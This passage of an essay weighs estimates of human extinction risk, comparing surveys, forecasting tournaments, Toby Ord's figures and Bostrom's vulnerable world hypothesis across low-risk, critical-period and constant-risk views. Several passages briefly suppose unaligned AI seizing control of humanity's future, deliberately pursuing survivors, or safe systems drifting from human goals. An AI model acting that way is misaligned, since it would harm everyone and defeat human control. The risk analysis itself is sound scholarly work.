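A more direct argument for a low figure is that humans are hard to wipe out. Billions of people are spread across almost every environment on Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. Most familiar dangers seem to fall short of this. One group of scientists estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, leaving about three billion alive. Another group expects less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how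 a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and they find a direct route from environmental damage to extinction implausible.

They are less reassuring about combined disasters. A civilisation recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid, and the worst past mass extinctions probably had several causes that reinforced one another. They also think that technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk. Unlike soot or drought, an advanced AI system or a group of people with engineered pathogens might deliberately pursue the survivors.

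Estimates of the risk from engineered disease show how much uncertainty can remain even after one danger is studied in detail. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate how many biological catastrophes on this scale to expect per century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) sets out their results. One method gave 0.005 to 0.02 per century, or roughly 0.005% to 0.02% a year, which alone is at least five times the low-risk ceiling. The other two gave at most 0.00014 per century, or 0.00014% a year, which is no more than about a seventh of the ceiling. The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest.

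### Surveys and forecasts of extinction

Other researchers have asked people for an overall judgement, and the best-known example is a survey at the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. According to Thorstad, the median answer was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. Respondents attributed most of that risk to new or future technologies. They had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than other equally well-informed people.

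Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report is the main source for a low figure, but its estimate of 0.0013% a year without AI is slightly above the low-risk ceiling. Adding any figure above zero from the report's separate range for AI moves the total further above that ceiling, and even 1% per century brings it to 0.011% a year.

About 170 people took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Clancy (2024) describes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record in short-term forecasting contests, and half were specialists from universities, laboratories and think tanks. They first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, then debated in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of other teams. They could revise their forecasts after every stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours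 on the exercise. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

| Estimate | Original figure | Yearly risk | Multiple of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | 230 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015, without AI | 0.13% per century | 0.0013% | 1.3 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015, AI only | 0 to 10% per century | 0 to 0.11% | 0 to 105 |
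| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 13 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 0.079% | 79 |

The superforecasters were the tournament's sceptics about extinction risk, but their estimate of 0.013% a year is still thirteen times the low-risk ceiling. If the risk stayed constant at that level, humanity would have a 28% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a one in 400,000 chance of lasting 100,000. Across the other estimates in Aird's database, Dickens found a median of 0.13% a year and a mean of 0.20%.

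ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a larger survey, about AI alone, of 2,778 published AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad. A 10% chance spread over a century would be about 0.1% a year, though "equally bad" includes outcomes in which people survive. The tournament came before this survey and before the rapid advances in AI of the past four years. Its 1% and 6% are what careful forecasters thought in 2022, and the same people might answer differently now.

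### Do forecasters expect the risk to fall?

All of these estimates end in 2100 or after a hundred years, but the three views differ most about what happens later. The tournament's pandemic questions still provide a hint, because they had three deadlines. Participants estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For engineered pathogens, the experts' median estimates were 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%, and the superforecasters' were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%. We can work out the yearly risk in each period by comparing each deadline with the one before.

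| Type of pathogen and group | 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Clancy concludes that both the experts and the superforecasters expect something like a time of perils for biology. The experts' answers fit the critical-period view closely, with risk that more than doubles after 2030 and falls to a seventh of its peak after 2050. In the superforecasters' answers, it doubles and then hardly falls.

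But the experts' estimates for pathogens that nobody engineered also peak between 2031 and 2050, and there is no obvious reason why natural disease would be most dangerous in those decades. More likely, people don't raise their estimates enough when the deadline moves from 2050 to 2100. If so, the same error explains part of the fall in the engineered risk. The medians for different deadlines may also come from different people. And a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is far less severe than extinction.

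### How far to trust the numbers

Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, meaning the best anyone can currently produce. He leans towards the superforecasters, but their record is on short-term questions that events soon settled. No one can build a record of forecasting human extinction, because no one would survive to learn from a correct prediction.

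The organisers could offer prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some other questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what their fellow forecasters would say. This encourages participants to take one another's arguments seriously, but a group can agree on a number and still be wrong. The groups still disagreed after the debate.

The experts and superforecasters also disagreed more as the outcomes became worse. The experts' median probability of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 is about two and a half times the superforecasters'. Clancy calculates that the experts' figure is 20 times the superforecasters' for yearly deaths from advanced biotechnology and 140 times for yearly extinction risk. The forecasters had some history to guide them on pandemics that kill one person in a hundred but almost none on events that kill everyone,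 so they had to rely on their general sense of how the world works. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins similarly argue that the events studied across the field can't be given well-founded probabilities, because they are extremely rare, unprecedented or the product of several interacting causes.

Weak evidence makes it harder to be sure of any figure, including a very low one, so it gives defenders of the low-risk view little reason to ignore the high estimates. A risk of 0.001% a year implies about a 0.08% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100. Someone who thinks the true risk is probably zero, but sees a 1.3% chance that the experts' 6% is right, already has an overall estimate that high (1.3% of 6%). If they see a 10% chance, their estimate is nearly eight times as high. A person can reasonably think that the risk is *most likely* below 0.001% a year, but to put the overall probability that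 low, they must be almost certain that the experts are wrong.

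## The critical-period view of Toby Ord and other longtermists

The critical-period view takes its other name, the "time of perils" view, from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined that on many planets life evolves, one species becomes intelligent, and its members discover science, which lets them save and take far more lives than before. Some civilisations agree on limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others die out. Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom.

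In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100. People could survive such a collapse, so his figure isn't an estimate of extinction risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad names Rees among the writers who think humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous period. Parfit's remark about the hinge of history followed in 2011.

### Why Ord thinks the danger cannot last

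*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) makes the fullest case for the view. Ord describes human history as a series of jumps in power, which came with farming, science and industry. He counts the first atomic explosion, in 1945, as the start of another, after which people were a greater threat to their own survival than nature was. He calls the period since then the Precipice.

Ord argues that humanity's wisdom has grown slowly if at all. He uses the word to mean the maturity, foresight and coordination that people need to avoid a mistake from which they could never recover. One of his examples is the Soviet submarine B-59, which an American warship was trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The captain had lost radio contact, thought war might have begun, and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any of the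 flotilla's other three submarines. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, and he refused. Ord concludes that humanity survived that day partly by luck and can't rely on luck forever. He puts the chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war at 10% to 50%, but warns readers not to confuse this with the chance of human extinction.

Ord estimates that humanity faced about a one in 100 risk of existential catastrophe in the twentieth century and faces about a one in six risk in the twenty-first. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, he expects the risk to rise further in each later century. He calls this unsustainable. Even if the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 40% chance of surviving five centuries and a 3% chance of surviving twenty. Ord therefore expects the critical period to end within a few centuries,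 either because humanity makes itself safe or because it suffers an existential catastrophe.

This reasoning works only if the risk is very high. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*) that the critical period could perhaps last a very long time if the risk were 1% a century.

It also doesn't support the critical-period view over the constant-risk view. If the risk stayed at one in six a century for as long as there were people, the dangerous period would still be short, lasting about six centuries on average, and it would always end in catastrophe. So Ord needs a separate argument that the risk would fall for those who survived.

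### One in six, and one in two

The table gives Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, most of which Aird discusses in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as permanent dictatorship and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
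| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources | 1 in 6 |

If the separate risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six. More than half of that comes from AI, and nuclear war and climate change contribute very little.

Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The total would be about 6% if they were all three times too high, and about 47% if they were all three times too low. Aird doubts anyone can be even that precise, and thinks it may be reasonable to remain unsure by a factor of ten or more.

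Ord's one-in-six estimate also accounts for his expectation that people will take these risks more seriously. If they carried on as they are, he would put the risk at about one in three. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before pulling the trigger.

Ord gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. He also thinks that humanity will very probably fulfil its potential if nothing destroys it, so the total risk must be nearly one in two. He puts the risk up to 2120 at one in six, which leaves up to one in three for later centuries. By his figures, most of the risk may therefore come after 2120.

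These numbers fit more than one kind of critical period. If the risk stayed at one in six per century for four centuries and then vanished, humanity would have a 48% chance of survival. If the risk started at one in six and fell by a quarter every century, the chance would be 50%, but the risk would take about 1,800 years to fall to 0.1% per century, roughly the highest level the low-risk view allows. Only the first case looks like a period of a few centuries with a clear end.

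### What had changed by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were well below the worst path that scientists had considered, and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. A foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had also withdrawn.

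He called the picture on pandemics and AI mixed. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but AI was making dangerous biological knowledge easier to obtain. On AI, he welcomed the new attention from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He was unsure what to make of the shift from game-playing systems to language models, which were not inherently agents pursuing their own goals. Developers have since built agents out of language models, which he had expected to be possible.

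Ord gave no new estimates. He had rounded most of the original ones to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed by that much. A risk could therefore double or halve without changing his published estimate, so the estimates are a poor guide to whether the critical period is ending.

### Existential security

Ord thinks humanity will probably get through the critical period. He hopes it will reach what he calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his comparison with fire, in which humanity has to put out the latest fire and also make changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks of the remaining risk as a budget that has to last for the whole future, so each generation can use only a little of it.

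In Ord's example, the risk of catastrophe starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century, which gives humanity a 90% chance of never suffering one. If the risk started at one in six and fell at the same pace, the chance would be only 17%, so gradual improvement is enough only after a large initial drop in risk.

Ord thinks people can achieve this because they cause the greatest risks and so can also act to reduce them. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people are now closer to being able to build global institutions than they were five centuries ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic. Much of the work, such as research into risks or a good institution for managing them, also continues to help in later centuries, so a constant effort could make the risk fall over time. People needn't foresee every danger if they have a reliable way of dealing with new ones as they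 appear.

The first of these reasons shows only that safety is possible. People also cause all wars, and they have never permanently stopped. The point about institutions is stronger, but institutions can decay. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control had disappointed him during Covid. One possible explanation he mentioned was that they had lost their skills over decades of not needing to prove them. If so, existential security would have a built-in weakness, because the institutions protecting a very safe world would rarely get practice.

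### Risks run once and risks run every year

Nick Bostrom distinguishes between step risks and state risks. A step risk comes from making a particular change, such as having an operation, and ends when the change is complete. A state risk comes from being in some condition, such as being a smoker, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. The long-run outlook depends on which kind of risk we face, but we can't tell that from an estimate for a single century.

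Ord's figure for AI is mostly a step risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future, which together give 10%. If somebody eventually creates such a system and the danger stays the same, the total risk is 20% no matter when it happens. Delay would help only if people used the time to make the step safer, and state risks would keep adding up in the meantime.

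Nuclear weapons pose a state risk, since every year in which countries keep missiles ready to launch brings another chance of a false alarm. So do engineered pandemics, as long as laboratories and armies are able to create them. Without AI, the risks on Ord's list still combine to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. At that rate humanity would have about one chance in 9,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. Getting safely past the arrival of advanced AI would therefore not be enough to end the critical period.

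A one-in-six risk over a century amounts to 0.18% a year. For the yearly risk to fall to the low-risk ceiling of 0.001%, more than 99% of it must either be a step risk or come from something that people can remove or defend against. Some of it might meet this condition. Governments could dismantle their nuclear weapons, and Ord is enthusiastic about genetic sequencing that could detect a new disease before anyone has symptoms.

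Some of the AI risk may also be a state risk. Aird couldn't tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers only AI systems that seize control or also people who deliberately misuse very powerful systems. Misuse would remain possible after humanity survived the first such system. Each new dangerous technology may be a step risk, but an endless series of them would be as deadly as a state risk.

### Thorstad's objection to the appeal to wisdom

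People who think that present risk is high usually argue that new technologies are dangerous. Future technologies will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that anyone who expects it to fall instead must explain how people will soon learn to control what they invent. Sagan and Ord both appeal to growing wisdom. Thorstad objects that they say little about what this wisdom consists of, why it should increase dramatically, or how it would quickly cut the risk by a large factor.

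Thorstad finds one modest version in Bostrom, who writes that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to become more used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad thinks this hope is reasonable but that such familiar trends are much too weak. Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a single agent that is still growing up and may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals do not become more virtuous. Thorstad examines two of these virtues in detail.

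A more united humanity would act for everyone, instead of each country looking after its own citizens. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people they act for by at most twenty, so preventing a catastrophe would become at most twenty times as important to them. He thinks the critical-period view needs an effect many times larger.

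His figures are slightly off, since only India and China have more than 5% of the world's population. For Britain, which has about 1%, the multiplier would be around 100. A more serious problem with the argument is that unity would not only make governments care about more people but also remove some of the causes of the danger. Ord estimates that the prospect of war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century, mostly by making other risks worse. A united world would have no great powers to fight such a war or race each other to build new weapons.

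Thorstad accepts that political reforms can help make governments more patient. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and others have experimented with citizens' assemblies. But he argues that the critical-period view would require largely impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future. Voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

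The best reply is that a great deal of safety requires no such sacrifice. If there is a one in six chance of catastrophe this century, people have a strong reason to reduce it for their own sake and their children's. Some precautions also have other benefits. Ord points out that cleaner indoor air would help against engineered diseases, prevent colds and flu, and require little of the public.

However, self-interest would weaken as the risk fell. At 0.01% a year, an existential catastrophe would be a far smaller danger to anyone alive than heart disease or cancer, but humanity would still have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Most of the benefit of lowering the risk further would go to people not yet born, so Thorstad's doubts about patience would apply fully.

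These replies help explain how a wiser humanity could reduce the risk, but they don't show that humanity will become wiser. Ord's talk contains evidence on both sides. Covid brought countries together for a few months before they divided along familiar lines. Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preventing the next pandemic. But 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the dangers of AI in 2023, and Ord thinks the world is moving in the right direction. The spending seems a better guide to how wise governments have become, because signing a declaration costs much less than disease surveillance.

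If Thorstad is right, the problem also affects Ord's estimate of present risk, because his figure of one in six depends on people responding to the danger. Anyone who sees no reason to expect a response should start from Ord's other figure, one in three, and be less confident that the risk will ever fall.

### How many longtermists hold this view?

Longtermists think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Dickens presented the popularity of the critical-period view among them as an impression, and the published evidence for it is mostly a few prominent names. Thorstad cites Ord and also Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2020 that richer societies would eventually spend enough on safety to bring the risk down. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, says that a version in which AI that shares our goals eliminates the other dangers seems "fairly common" among people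 who worry about existential risk from AI. It quotes several scholars in support, including one who thinks the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, but adds that they don't necessarily accept the whole view.

MacAskill accepts only part of the critical-period view. In 2018 he described humanity's first stage as reducing extinction risk "down basically to zero", which is close to Ord's existential security. But he has put the risk this century at about 1% or less, and he doubts that our time is the most influential. Ord replied that if dying out this century would make it the most important century, and the chance of its being the most important is only one in a million, then the chance of dying out this century can't be higher than one in a million. He doesn't believe anyone can establish such a low risk just by considering how many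 centuries there might be. He prefers to start from the estimate that about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which puts the chance that this century is the most important closer to one in twenty.

Surveys are little help in measuring the view's popularity, because someone who expects a high risk up to 2100 may expect it to fall or stay high afterwards. Few of the individual estimates in Aird's database extend beyond 2120 either.

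We can't tell how many people hold this view from how many work to prevent extinction, because people may act on the view without thinking it is true. Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that someone might need to argue from the AI-centred version to the conclusion that reducing existential risk matters far more than anything else. If all 18 were necessary and each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the argument would have a 15% chance of being sound. With a 75% chance for each, that would fall to about 0.6%. Rethink Priorities doesn't claim that every premise is necessary, but it thinks it reasonable to give the argument a low probability.

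That low probability is for a much broader claim than the critical-period view. Some of its premises are about morality or whether the future will be good for animals, not about whether extinction risk will fall. Even so, Rethink Priorities points out that a 10% chance that the conclusion is true could be enough to justify prioritizing existential risk, because so many future lives would be at stake. A donor who reasons this way will fund the same projects as one who is sure that humanity is in a critical period. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who puts the present risk at only 1% might still find the case for reducing it strong.

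## The view that high risk will continue

The constant-risk view starts from the same evidence as the critical-period view. Defenders of both think people have made the world far more dangerous than nature ever did, but defenders of the constant-risk view see no good reason to think people will stop.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts much of Ord's practical advice about caution but rejects any appeal to what might happen a million years from now. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes and disputes, he says that many or all future generations with technology at least as powerful as ours will face a substantial existential risk, "perhaps 1/100 per century or more". At exactly 1 in 100 per century, humanity's chance of surviving a million years, or ten thousand centuries, is about 2 in 10^44.

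### Old threats, new threats and cheaper threats

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, gives three reasons why the danger should continue.

First, old threats persist. An AI system that shares human goals at first might later stop sharing them, or somebody might steal or manipulate a safe one, so developers might not be able to solve the problem once and for all, as people usually imagine. People would then have to guard AI systems indefinitely, much as they guard nuclear weapons. The essay treats nuclear war as something like a best case, because institutions and norms have brought the risk below its Cold War level. Ord judged in 2024 that nuclear risk had risen again, which fits the essay's argument about persistent threats better than the decline since the Cold War does.

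Second, people keep inventing new threats. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI all appeared within about a century, and the essay argues that it is hard to imagine many more centuries of technological progress without many more dangers. This is especially awkward for longtermists, because the futures they hope for usually involve a great deal of technology. Still, one century is a short record to extrapolate from, and if technology eventually reaches a limit, as Ord thinks it might, new threats will stop appearing.

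Third, the means of destruction get cheaper. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR have made it easier to engineer a pathogen, and the essay predicts the same in other fields. This seems the most persuasive reason, because it requires no further discoveries. An old danger can grow because more people can afford the technology behind it, and a new one can spread faster.

### How the essay reaches 8,200 years

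The essay assumes a steady long-run risk. These pressures might suggest a rising one, but the essay describes that as too pessimistic. It puts the present risk at 1 in 1,087 a year, or about 9% a century, which is deliberately lower than Ord's one in six. It also describes as unrealistic any estimate that our century is more than ten times as dangerous as a typical future one. In the essay's model, the risk stays at its present level for a hundred years, falls over the next hundred, and then remains for ever at 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the present risk.

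Humanity's expected lifespan is the sum of the probabilities that it is still alive in each future year. The first two centuries contribute a little under 200 years. Humanity has about an 87% chance of surviving them, and if it does, it lasts another 10,000 years on average, which contributes about 8,700. The essay's total is 8,200 years. These inputs seem to give a figure closer to 8,900, but the difference isn't important. At 125 million births a year, 8,200 years is time for about a trillion more people.

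An average of 8,200 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.012% a year. That is twelve times the ceiling of the low-risk view, but only a sixteenth of the 0.2% that Dickens used as his main example of a high risk. Schwitzgebel's 1 in 100 per century, or 0.01% a year, is almost the same as the 0.012%. The essay also has the risk falling about tenfold within two centuries, because it partly accepts that the present is unusually dangerous. It therefore defends a mixture of two views, in which there is a critical period but the time after it isn't safe.

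The result depends heavily on the limit of ten, which the essay calls highly subjective. If our century were a hundred times as dangerous as a typical later one, humanity would last about 90,000 years on average, and if it were a thousand times as dangerous, about 900,000. The essay's own figures also make the limit hard to defend. Humanity's survival record suggests that natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, so a present risk of 1 in 1,087 a year is at least eighty times what our ancestors faced. If people could raise the risk eightyfold, it isn't obvious why they could never lower it more than tenfold.

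Falling may be harder than rising, though, because people can't easily forget how to make a weapon.

### More people, laboratories and nuclear rivals

One reader of the essay added that lingering risks grow with the number of people able to cause a disaster. The risk from ten laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens might be acceptable even if the risk from a hundred is not. If each laboratory had a 0.001% chance a year of starting a fatal pandemic, the total risk would be about 0.01% a year with ten laboratories and 0.1% with a hundred.

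The number of possible nuclear conflicts grows even faster. Two nuclear powers make one pair of potential enemies, the present nine make 36, and twenty would make 190. Most pairs, such as Britain and France, are not hostile, so the danger need not grow in proportion, but one hostile pair is enough for a nuclear war.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) turns a similar worry into a mathematical model that covers civilisations on other planets as well as our own. Until now, few people have been able to end civilisation, but biotechnology may give that power to thousands or millions. The model has one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and another for the psychology of its members and their society. Together, these put an upper limit on the civilisation's lifespan.

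A simpler calculation shows why the numbers matter. Suppose each person capable of causing human extinction has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year.

| People with the ability | Annual extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | About 10% |

The risk in the first row is well within the low-risk view, while the risk in the last would cause human extinction within a few decades, even though the average person is equally peaceful in both. If the number of people with the ability grew a thousandfold, each of them would have to become a thousand times less likely to use it for the risk to stay constant. Wider access is therefore an argument that the risk will rise, and something else would have to hold it steady.

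### Drawing inventions from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care.

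Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, Bostrom thinks governments could not have kept the secret for long, and a few people would have used them out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

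Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

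Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause a catastrophe. Halving the group helps only if the number required lies between the old size and the new one. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, a halving covers about 0.3 of a step. If the required number could be anywhere within a range of three to six steps, the halving makes a difference in 5% to 10% of cases.

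Bostrom says plainly that his hypothesis does not mean civilisation is doomed, and he lists four ways to escape the danger:

- restrict technological development
- change people's motives, so that nobody wants to use the destructive technology
- create policing good enough to stop almost every attempt
- create global institutions that can make countries cooperate, even when their security is at stake

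He sees limited promise in the first two. Stopping invention altogether would be close to impossible, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He argues that only the last two offer general protection. In one of his illustrations of effective policing, everybody has to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the feed whenever software flags something suspicious. He largely sets aside the objections to such a system. An important one here is that it might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of something nearly as bad, because a government with that much power could become the permanent dictatorship that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

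The urn gives the constant-risk view less support than it first seems to. Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also sets the bar for devastation far below extinction. Any event that kills 15% of the world's population counts, and so does one that halves the world economy for more than a decade. Humanity could suffer many such disasters and survive. (He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but it is not the one he mainly discusses.)

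The urn model also doesn't naturally produce a constant risk. If each year's inventions had the same small chance of including a black ball, the risk of drawing one would be steady, but it would rise if people invented things faster and fall if the urn began to empty. Once somebody drew a black ball, the danger would jump and stay high until people found a defence or lost the technology. That pattern fits the view that risk is low now and high later at least as well as it fits the constant-risk view.

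Bostrom describes one way danger could persist for a very long time. In the worst version of his scenario about easy nuclear weapons, society collapses until people can no longer build a bomb. They still remember how, or work it out again later, so the threat returns as soon as they relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

### Believing in a constant risk and assuming one

Many calculations assume a constant risk even though the people who made them don't believe the risk will stay constant. *The discount rate is not zero* says that the actual rate will fluctuate unpredictably and uses a constant as an average. Ord calculated the effect of a one-in-six risk every century to show that such a risk could not last long. Thorstad assumes a constant risk in one of his models to see how it would affect the value of preventing extinction. None of these calculations is evidence that the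 risk will stay high, even though any constant risk makes extinction almost certain eventually.

An average works if the risk goes up and down within a single future, since survival over a period depends only on the average rate. It can be badly misleading if we don't know which of several futures we are in. Suppose the long-run risk is equally likely to be 0.02% a year or 0.0001%. The average is about 0.01%, and a constant risk of 0.01% would give humanity a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. Its real chance is about 45%, because it will very probably last that long if the lower rate is correct. *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects to the Stern Review's 0.1% on these grounds, arguing that a constant rate is appropriate only if we are sure the yearly risk is fixed.

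### One chance in 10^174

Dickens's main objection to the constant-risk view was that it leads to an unbelievable number. At 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of lasting another 200,000 years is

0.998^200,000 ≈ 1 in 10^174

Humanity has already lasted about that long, so he thought we should begin by expecting it to last about as long again. Nuclear weapons or the prospect of hostile AI might make us think this less likely, but he thought that lowering the probability to 1 in 10^174 would take an absurd amount of evidence, and he doubted that people could be so confident about anything.

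Aird replied that Dickens was making the wrong comparison. Our long survival is evidence about natural extinction risk, which is probably less than 1 in 87,000 a year. To believe in a total risk of 0.2%, or 1 in 500, we need only believe that human activity has multiplied the natural risk by 174 (the same number appears in Dickens's exponent by coincidence). Aird found this far easier to accept. He agreed that humanity would almost certainly not last 200,000 years at that rate, but he didn't think anyone was claiming it would.

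Aird is right that the view isn't refuted just because it gives humanity a tiny chance of long-term survival, since that chance may really be tiny. Dickens could answer that humanity has already survived for 200,000 years, which suggests that the risk is low. But Aird's point is that the risk has recently risen, which makes past survival weaker evidence about the future.

His figure of 174 is a minimum, because 1 in 87,000 is an upper limit on natural risk. If the natural rate were 1 in 870,000, the increase would have to be 1,740-fold, which is still modest compared with 10^174.

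However, Aird's comparison supports only the claim that the risk is high *now*, which is also part of the critical-period view. A 174-fold increase could be temporary or permanent. Aird himself said people would probably try to escape such a dangerous state, which is a reason to think it would be temporary.

Dickens's number is humanity's chance of survival if the risk stays at 0.2% for 200,000 years. Someone who believes in a lasting high risk can give a much higher chance, because they need not be certain that the risk will last. Suppose they are 99% confident that it will stay at 0.2%, but see a 1% chance that it will soon fall to 0.001%. At the lower rate, humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they should put the overall chance at about 0.14%, or roughly 1 in 700. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that they are wrong about the risk staying high. To reach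 anything like 1 in 10^174, they would have to rule out a fall in risk with a certainty that nobody could justify.

So Dickens has a good objection to being certain that the risk will stay high, but not to thinking that it probably will. His objection is also much weaker against the lower rates that the view's defenders propose. In the model with an 8,200-year average, humanity has about one chance in 550 million of lasting another 200,000 years. Those odds still imply extreme confidence in extinction, but far less than odds of 1 in 10^174 do.

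### How confident a defender must be

The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that uncertainty has a similar effect on discount rates, and Shulman's *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022) cited this result against the essay. Shulman thinks that civilisation, if it survives, has a better than even chance of reaching a safe and stable state within a few centuries, through a mix of better technology, lasting agreements and settlement in space. He wrote that the essay's argument required far more than 99% confidence that this would never happen, and he doubted that even 50% confidence was justified.

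On his own figures, the essay's estimate of 8,200 years holds up only for someone who is at least 99.99% sure that humanity will never reach the safe state. Asked how dangerous that state would be, he suggested a risk of around one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as our world being a simulation that somebody switches off. At that rate humanity would last 100 million years on average, so even a 1% chance of reaching the safe state adds about a million years to its expected future, roughly 120 times the essay's estimate. For the safe state to add no more than another 8,200 years, its probability would have to be below about 0.008%.

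One reply to Shulman was that the supposedly safe state might still be dangerous, because hostile AI systems could keep appearing even in a world with trustworthy ones. The person who replied thought that this alone might carry an extinction risk of 1% to 5% a century. Humanity would then last between 2,000 and 10,000 years on average, much as the essay says. But the reply supports the essay's figure only if it is almost certainly right, since even a small chance that Shulman's estimate is correct would again raise the average far above that figure. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. This is only a subjective judgement, but even a chance a hundred times lower would raise the average well above 8,200 years.

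However, Shulman's objection is about that average, and an average can be a poor guide to what will probably happen. Somebody who gives a 90% chance to a lasting risk of 0.01% a year and a 10% chance to Shulman's safe state would think that humanity will most likely be extinct within 10,000 years. Yet their average estimate of how long humanity will survive would be about ten million years.

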